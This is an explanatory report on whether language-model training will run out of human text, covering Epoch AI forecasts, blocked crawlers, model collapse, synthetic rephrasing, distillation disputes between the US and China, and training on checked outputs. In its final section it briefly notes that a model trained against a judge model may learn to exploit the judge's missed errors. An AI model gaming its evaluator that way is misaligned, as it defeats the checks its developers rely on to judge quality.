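Developers often depart from the compute-optimal split by overtraining, which means using more text per parameter to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The model is slightly worse than a compute-optimal one trained with the same compute, but the saving is worth it if enough people use it. Fivefold overtraining means 100 tokens per parameter, so the 20 in the formula becomes 100 and *D* rises by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. Datasets grow by that much in about 11 months, so the forecast date becomes roughly a year earlier, 2027. With hundredfold overtraining, *D* is ten times as large, and Epoch AI's forecast date was 2025. Meta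 overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about tenfold.

The date is also sensitive to the growth rate, and Epoch AI's figures for that rate differ. *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch in 2025, puts dataset growth at 2.7 times a year, while Epoch's table of models gives 3.7 for language models. At 3.7, datasets would grow from 10 trillion to 400 trillion tokens in 2.8 years instead of 4.2, and reach the limit around the end of 2026.

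In its 2025 report, Epoch AI kept its overall conclusion that training runs could use all public human text before 2030, especially with overtraining. It was more optimistic than before about images, video and audio, which it said might increase the stock tenfold or more. In 2024 it had estimated that images and video were equivalent to about 1,650 trillion tokens, and thought this too little to prevent a bottleneck. Both figures are uncertain because there is no agreed way to convert video into text tokens.

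### Checking the forecast against the models of 2026

The leading American companies rarely disclose how many tokens they use, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives data on the compute used in Anthropic's training runs. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). This includes training after pretraining, as backslashN pointed out on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

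Epoch's formula converts that ceiling into tokens. The results below are inferences from the formula, since Anthropic has not published token counts.

| Tokens per parameter | Most tokens a run of 10^26 operations could use | Share of a 400-trillion-token stock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 18 trillion | 5% |
| 100 (fivefold overtraining) | 41 trillion | 10% |
| 2,000 (hundredfold overtraining) | 183 trillion | 46% |

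So even with hundredfold overtraining, most of these models would have used less than half of the effective stock. Anthropic's compute also seems to have grown more slowly than the forecast assumed for the largest runs. If a run of 5×10^28 operations took place in 2028 and compute grew four to five times a year, the largest runs of 2026 would use at least 2×10^27 operations, twenty times the ceiling for most Claude models.

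But Vladimir Nesov noted in reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models may be above the ceiling. Other developers may also use more compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A competitor that spent 10^27 operations with fivefold overtraining would need 129 trillion tokens.

The formula also suits older designs better than current ones. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Nesov guessed that the compute-optimal ratio for such a model is 60 to 120 tokens per active parameter, so the compute-optimal amount of data for 10^26 operations would be 32 to 45 trillion tokens.

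Some developers use far more text than that. Epoch's table, last updated with entries from August 2025, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 36 trillion tokens and 4.8×10^24 operations, an amount of compute for which the formula gives only 4 trillion tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used about the same compute, and the table puts its dataset at 150 trillion tokens. That figure is an estimate, because OpenAI has said only that it used trillions. Either model's total may also include synthetic text. If the estimate is right and most of the text was human, training a fairly small model had already used more than a third of the effective stock by 2025. The forecast's central case therefore seems to have overestimated compute, at least for Anthropic, and underestimated how much text developers use with it. These errors partly offset each other, so 2028 remains plausible but poorly supported.

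No public figure shows that a developer has used the whole stock. Villalobos and colleagues forecast when a single training run would use all the text, and the earliest year in their interval was 2026. The staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cite the paper to support their premise that developers have largely exhausted the open web, a claim the paper does not make. The premise is closer to the truth for good text used only once in training. Without the allowance for repetition, the stock is about 100 trillion tokens, and 36 trillion is already more than a third of that.

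### Closed websites, private text and "peak data"

The stock of text available to developers can shrink if websites refuse access. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits training data, reported on the sites behind C4, a widely used collection of web text. Within a year, sites holding about 5 percent of C4's tokens had fully barred AI crawlers through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Among the most important and actively maintained sources, the share was 28 percent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the collection. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

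These restrictions have only a small effect on the forecast date. If the same shares applied to the whole web, losing 5 percent of the stock would bring full use forward by about three weeks, and losing 45 percent by about eight months. Developers also keep the copies they have already made, and some crawlers ignore robots.txt. The restrictions probably do more harm to the quality of the available text, since the sites most likely to block crawlers include news publishers and others whose text is current and carefully edited.

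Private text could push the date later. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half. They doubted that anyone would do so, because it would gravely violate users' privacy, much of the text is poor, and the text is divided among rival companies. A company like Tencent could train on its own share, subject to the law, but the delay would be even shorter. Paying people to write is no better. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

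Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularized the term "peak data" for this worry at a conference in December 2024. He said AI had reached peak data because there is only one internet, and that pretraining as people knew it would end. According to Data Stewards, Stanford's annual AI Index also reports concern about "peak data" and says the supply could run out between 2026 and 2032. Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind disagreed in November 2025, when the company released Gemini 3. He wrote that the improvement over the previous model was as large as any the team had seen, and that there were no walls in sight.

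Both could be right, because Sutskever was talking about the supply of text and Vinyals about results. The evidence from 2026 favours Vinyals, since pretraining has clearly not stalled. Radar Digital reported an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Anthropic attributes much of its recent progress to better algorithms. Neither METR's estimate nor Anthropic's account shows how much new human text the companies added.

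Progress could continue after a training run had used all the text, though less efficiently. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's authors, told Fortune (2024) that a developer short of data "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore". Developers could still enlarge their models while keeping the dataset fixed, and Besiroglu and his co-authors calculated that this would bring gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. They expected developers to find other ways around the shortage by then, and considered synthetic data one of the most promising.

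## Synthetic data as a substitute for human text

A developer who runs short of human text can use a model to generate more text. The main objection to this synthetic data is that a model's mistakes and omissions will pass into the next model trained on its output. The best-known test of this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*.

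### Model collapse

The team started with OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset instead of the articles, had it generate the training data for the one after it, and continued to a ninth generation.

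The model trained on real articles reached a perplexity of 34, where lower is better. Training on generated text raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. In one example, the researchers prompted each generation of the model with a passage about who designed medieval church towers. The original model continued with muddled remarks about architecture, the fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

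When models are trained on text generated by other models, rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions some fact, and a model that has learned every frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 percent. In that case, a model trained only on those documents cannot learn the fact, and neither can later models trained only on its output. Real models also introduce errors. Shumailov and colleagues called the resulting loss of variety and accuracy "model collapse."

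In reply, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that in practice new data adds to the old and does not replace it. They trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, the loss rose. When they added the output to everything that came before, including the original stories, the loss stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data in this test was synthetic.)

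A simpler case shows why. Each generation fits a linear model to noisy data points, then produces new points, with fresh noise, for the next generation. Let *E* be the expected error of the first model, which sees only real data. If new points replace old ones, every generation adds its full share of error:

error after *n* generations = *n* × *E*

If the new points join the old ones, those from generation *i* make up only 1/*i* of the dataset when they arrive. Their noise moves the fitted model by 1/*i* as much, and the squared error by 1/*i*²:

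error after *n* generations = *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) < *E* × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 × *E*

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times *E* with replacement but only 1.63 times *E* with accumulation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a dataset that grows as fast as the accumulated one but contains only the latest model's output. The error in that case is about 5.2 times *E* after 100 generations and keeps rising without limit, so a larger dataset is not enough without the real data.

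The two papers are compatible because Shumailov and colleagues replaced the human text, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept it. In a second experiment, Shumailov's team gave each generation of models a random 10 percent of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. They concluded that developers who crawled the web before language models became common would have a lasting advantage. This advantage is probably small for general web text, since anyone can still download Common Crawl's older archives.

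Some loss may remain even with accumulation. When Gerstgrasser's team repeated the test with models that generate pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. Avoiding collapse is also not enough for a developer who is short of text and needs synthetic data that improves the model. In the linear case, the first model always has the lowest error, so synthetic data never helps.

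### Rephrasing

The most promising method for pretraining is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites existing documents and the developer trains on the results. In an example from *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026), a document states that the American military developed the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert opinion, in the 1950s and 1960s. The rewriting model turns this into a question about the method's origin, followed by the answer, so the developer can train on the same fact in another form.

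Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models to compare mixtures of web text and synthetic text. The models had 100 million to 3 billion parameters and were trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The synthetic text came from a model with 7 billion parameters, which rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and wrote new textbook chapters from keywords.

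Rephrased text on its own was no better than web text, and textbook chapters on their own were clearly worse. Mixtures did much better. A model trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster when the dataset was large. The best share of rephrased text settled at about 30 percent. This fits the theory of collapse, because the best results came from datasets that were mostly human text.

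A leading developer would probably gain less than the speed-up suggests. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, and rewriting a messy page in clear English brings some of the same benefit as filtering. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) found in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* that rewriting helped less when they switched to another filtered collection, and suggested that good human text benefits less from rewriting.

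### What it costs

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the generator, compared with six per parameter for training. Suppose a developer uses a 12-billion-parameter model to generate 1.9 trillion tokens:

2 × (12 × 10^9) × (1.9 × 10^12) ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 operations

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens, including the synthetic ones, takes about 3.0 × 10^23 operations, so generating the synthetic tokens adds about 15 percent to the computation. But a model that rephrases text also has to process the source. Roberts and colleagues count two more operations per parameter for each source token and assume that the rewrite is as long as the source, which raises the added computation to about 30 percent.

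Rewriting takes a smaller share of compute relative to training as the model being trained grows, if the generator stays small. Roberts's group trained a 22-billion-parameter model on text, 32 percent of which a 1.7-billion-parameter model had rewritten. By their formula, the rewriting took less than 2 percent as much compute as the training. Developers can also reuse the rewritten text to train several models. Compute is therefore unlikely to prevent rephrasing, though it matters more for methods that keep retraining the generator.

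Synthetic data can improve a model in three ways. It can help the model learn more from the same facts, pass on knowledge from a stronger generator, or bring in new information from an outside check. Only the outside check adds information that wasn't already in the human text or an existing model.

### Learning more from the same text

Yu and Xiong, at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to get more out of a fixed supply of text. Their method, SynPro, trains a generator to rewrite documents, rewarding it for good writing, faithfulness to the source and text that the current model can still learn from. Whenever the model stops improving, they update the generator and rewrite the same documents again.

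They gave each model a tenth of the text that compute-optimal training would require. They measured the benefit in "effective tokens", the amount of fresh human text that would produce the same test scores if the model trained on it once.

| Model size | Human text available | Effective tokens, plain repetition | Effective tokens, SynPro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2 times |
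| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7 times |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4 times |

The headline figure of 5.2 comes from the smallest model, and the gain shrinks as the models grow. SynPro did improve test scores by 7 to 8 percent over repetition at all three sizes, which supports Yu and Xiong's claim that the benefits persist in larger models. But these scores may overstate the method's benefit, because most of the tests consist of questions and SynPro turns documents into questions and answers. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 53.9 percent with SynPro and 56.5 percent with fresh human text.

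SynPro's generator had about a billion parameters and had already been trained on other text, so it could have added information from that text to the rewrites. The faithfulness reward was meant to prevent this. Without the reward, the gain for the smallest model fell from 5.2 to 2.1 times. If added information were the main source of the gain, removing the reward should have increased it, although a generator this small also produces false statements, which could have contributed to the drop.

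Roberts and colleagues ran a cleaner test, using a rewriter that could add little information from outside the original text. They trained it on the same 5 billion tokens of human text that it would rewrite, and made it the same size as the model they wanted to improve. They then taught it to follow instructions with 1,000 documents that a stronger model had rewritten. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, a mixture of human text and rewrites gave a lower loss on general text than the best run on human text alone. The best share of rewrites in the mixture grew with the compute budget. For the largest of these models it rose from 13 percent to 71 percent, far above the 30 percent that Kang's group found with plentiful web text. On question answering, however, repeating the human text worked better at small compute budgets.

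These results support the view that repetition leaves much of a text unlearned, but they would not remove the limit on human text. If datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, a 3.4- to 5.2-fold gain over repetition would delay full use of the effective stock by 1.4 to 1.9 years. This gain may also overlap with the one Kim and colleagues got from stronger weight decay and averaged models, since both methods reduce overfitting.

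Nobody has published such a test at the scale of the leading models. Kang and colleagues say their trends need checking above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. Roberts's 22-billion-parameter model is much larger than the others, but its training took 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the ceiling that Anthropic gave for most Claude models of 2026. It did better with rewrites than without, and Roberts and colleagues cite this against a forecast by Qin and colleagues that paraphrasing would stop helping above 7 billion parameters. This result is weak evidence for ordinary training, because the cost formula Roberts and colleagues use implies that the model saw only about 75 billion tokens, or 3.4 per parameter, and Qin's group found that paraphrases lose value as tokens per parameter increase.

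### Knowledge borrowed from a stronger model

For the 22-billion-parameter model, Roberts and colleagues used SmolLM2 as the rewriter, which had trained on 11 trillion tokens, including specialised collections of mathematics and code. The best share of rewrites was 32 percent for general text but 100 percent for mathematics and code. The researchers concluded that mathematics and code were easier to learn from SmolLM2's rewrites than from the original web pages, so much of the benefit came from SmolLM2's earlier training.

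The generator's ability did not strictly limit the ability of the model trained on its text. The 22-billion-parameter model predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute, though it was slightly worse on average. A bigger generator is not always better. In Kang's experiments, rewrites from an 8-billion-parameter model beat those from a 3-billion-parameter one, but those from a 70-billion-parameter model did no better. Pratyush Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI found that the benefit of a larger generator levelled off at about 3 billion parameters. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in showing that rewritten data works, but no obvious interest in showing that small generators are enough.

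The gains from turning human text into synthetic data are limited. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) describes a method that turns web documents into synthetic mathematics data. According to Roberts and colleagues, a 123-billion-parameter model generated the data, and the gains levelled off near 300 billion tokens.

### Distillation between the United States and China

Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and it becomes contentious when the stronger model belongs to a competitor. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in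 two languages and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on them. They could reuse the answers without querying o1 again.

Distillation is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. The White House accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar complaints earlier that year.

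The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made a more detailed accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

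The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that being aware of the campaigns does not mean the government directed them, and reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral and common technique, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. But the owners of those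 models published them for others to use, whereas the American complaint is about closed models whose terms forbid distillation.

The agencies' account lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. The discrepancy may just reflect a careless date range, and it does not refute the main charge.

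It is harder to establish how much distillation helped. AsiaOne reports conflicting opinions but no measurement. A US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation cannot have replaced human text in pretraining, because even 100 billion distilled tokens would be only 0.3 percent of the 36 trillion on which Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B. It matters in later training, where a few thousand good examples can teach a particular skill, and where it could save a developer a great deal of research and compute.

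Distillation therefore lets a company benefit from data it never collected, which weakens any national advantage in data. It also leaves the company dependent on the stronger model. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### New information from an outside check

In mathematics and code, a model can learn from its own output without a stronger model to copy, because the developer can check its answers. A developer can multiply two polynomials, ask the model to factor the result, and check the answer by multiplying the factors. For code, the developer can run the model's program on test cases.

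Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 5 percent of the time and makes 100 independent attempts at one. On average five will be correct, and the chance of at least one correct attempt is 99.4 percent. The developer checks the attempts, discards the failures and trains the model on the rest. The model should then solve similar problems more often and can move on to harder ones. The check adds information because the model could not reliably identify its own correct attempts. It also keeps most errors out of the next round of training, which did not happen in the experiments on model collapse.

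Training a model on outputs that pass a check works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Checks can also miss mistakes. A wrong argument can end in the right number, and a program can pass every test but fail on an untested input. Formal proof is stricter because a proof checker such as Lean verifies each step, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended claim. Simulation can provide a similar check for robots, to the extent that its physics is accurate.

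Developers can rarely check answers to open-ended questions both cheaply and reliably. No program can determine whether an essay gives the right weight to each cause of a war, or whether a contract will protect a client in ten years. Developers can check the essay's dates and quotations, but getting those right isn't enough to make the essay good. Experts can judge the rest, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree.

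Another model can judge quickly, but it can apply only what it has already learned, and the model in training may learn to exploit the errors it misses. Yu and Xiong saw a similar problem when they trained their rewriter without the reward for faithfulness. The average similarity between rewrites and sources, where 1 is a perfect match, fell to 0.52, compared with 0.68 before this training and 0.75 with all the rewards. They could correct the drift because they had the source document for comparison, but there is no such source when a model answers a new question.

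People who use AI systems provide another check. Shumailov and colleagues expected data on genuine human interactions with these systems to become more valuable as generated text spread across the web. A programmer who runs a suggested fix and keeps it has tested it in a way the model could not, but a reader's approval of an essay is weaker evidence because a pleasing answer can still be wrong.
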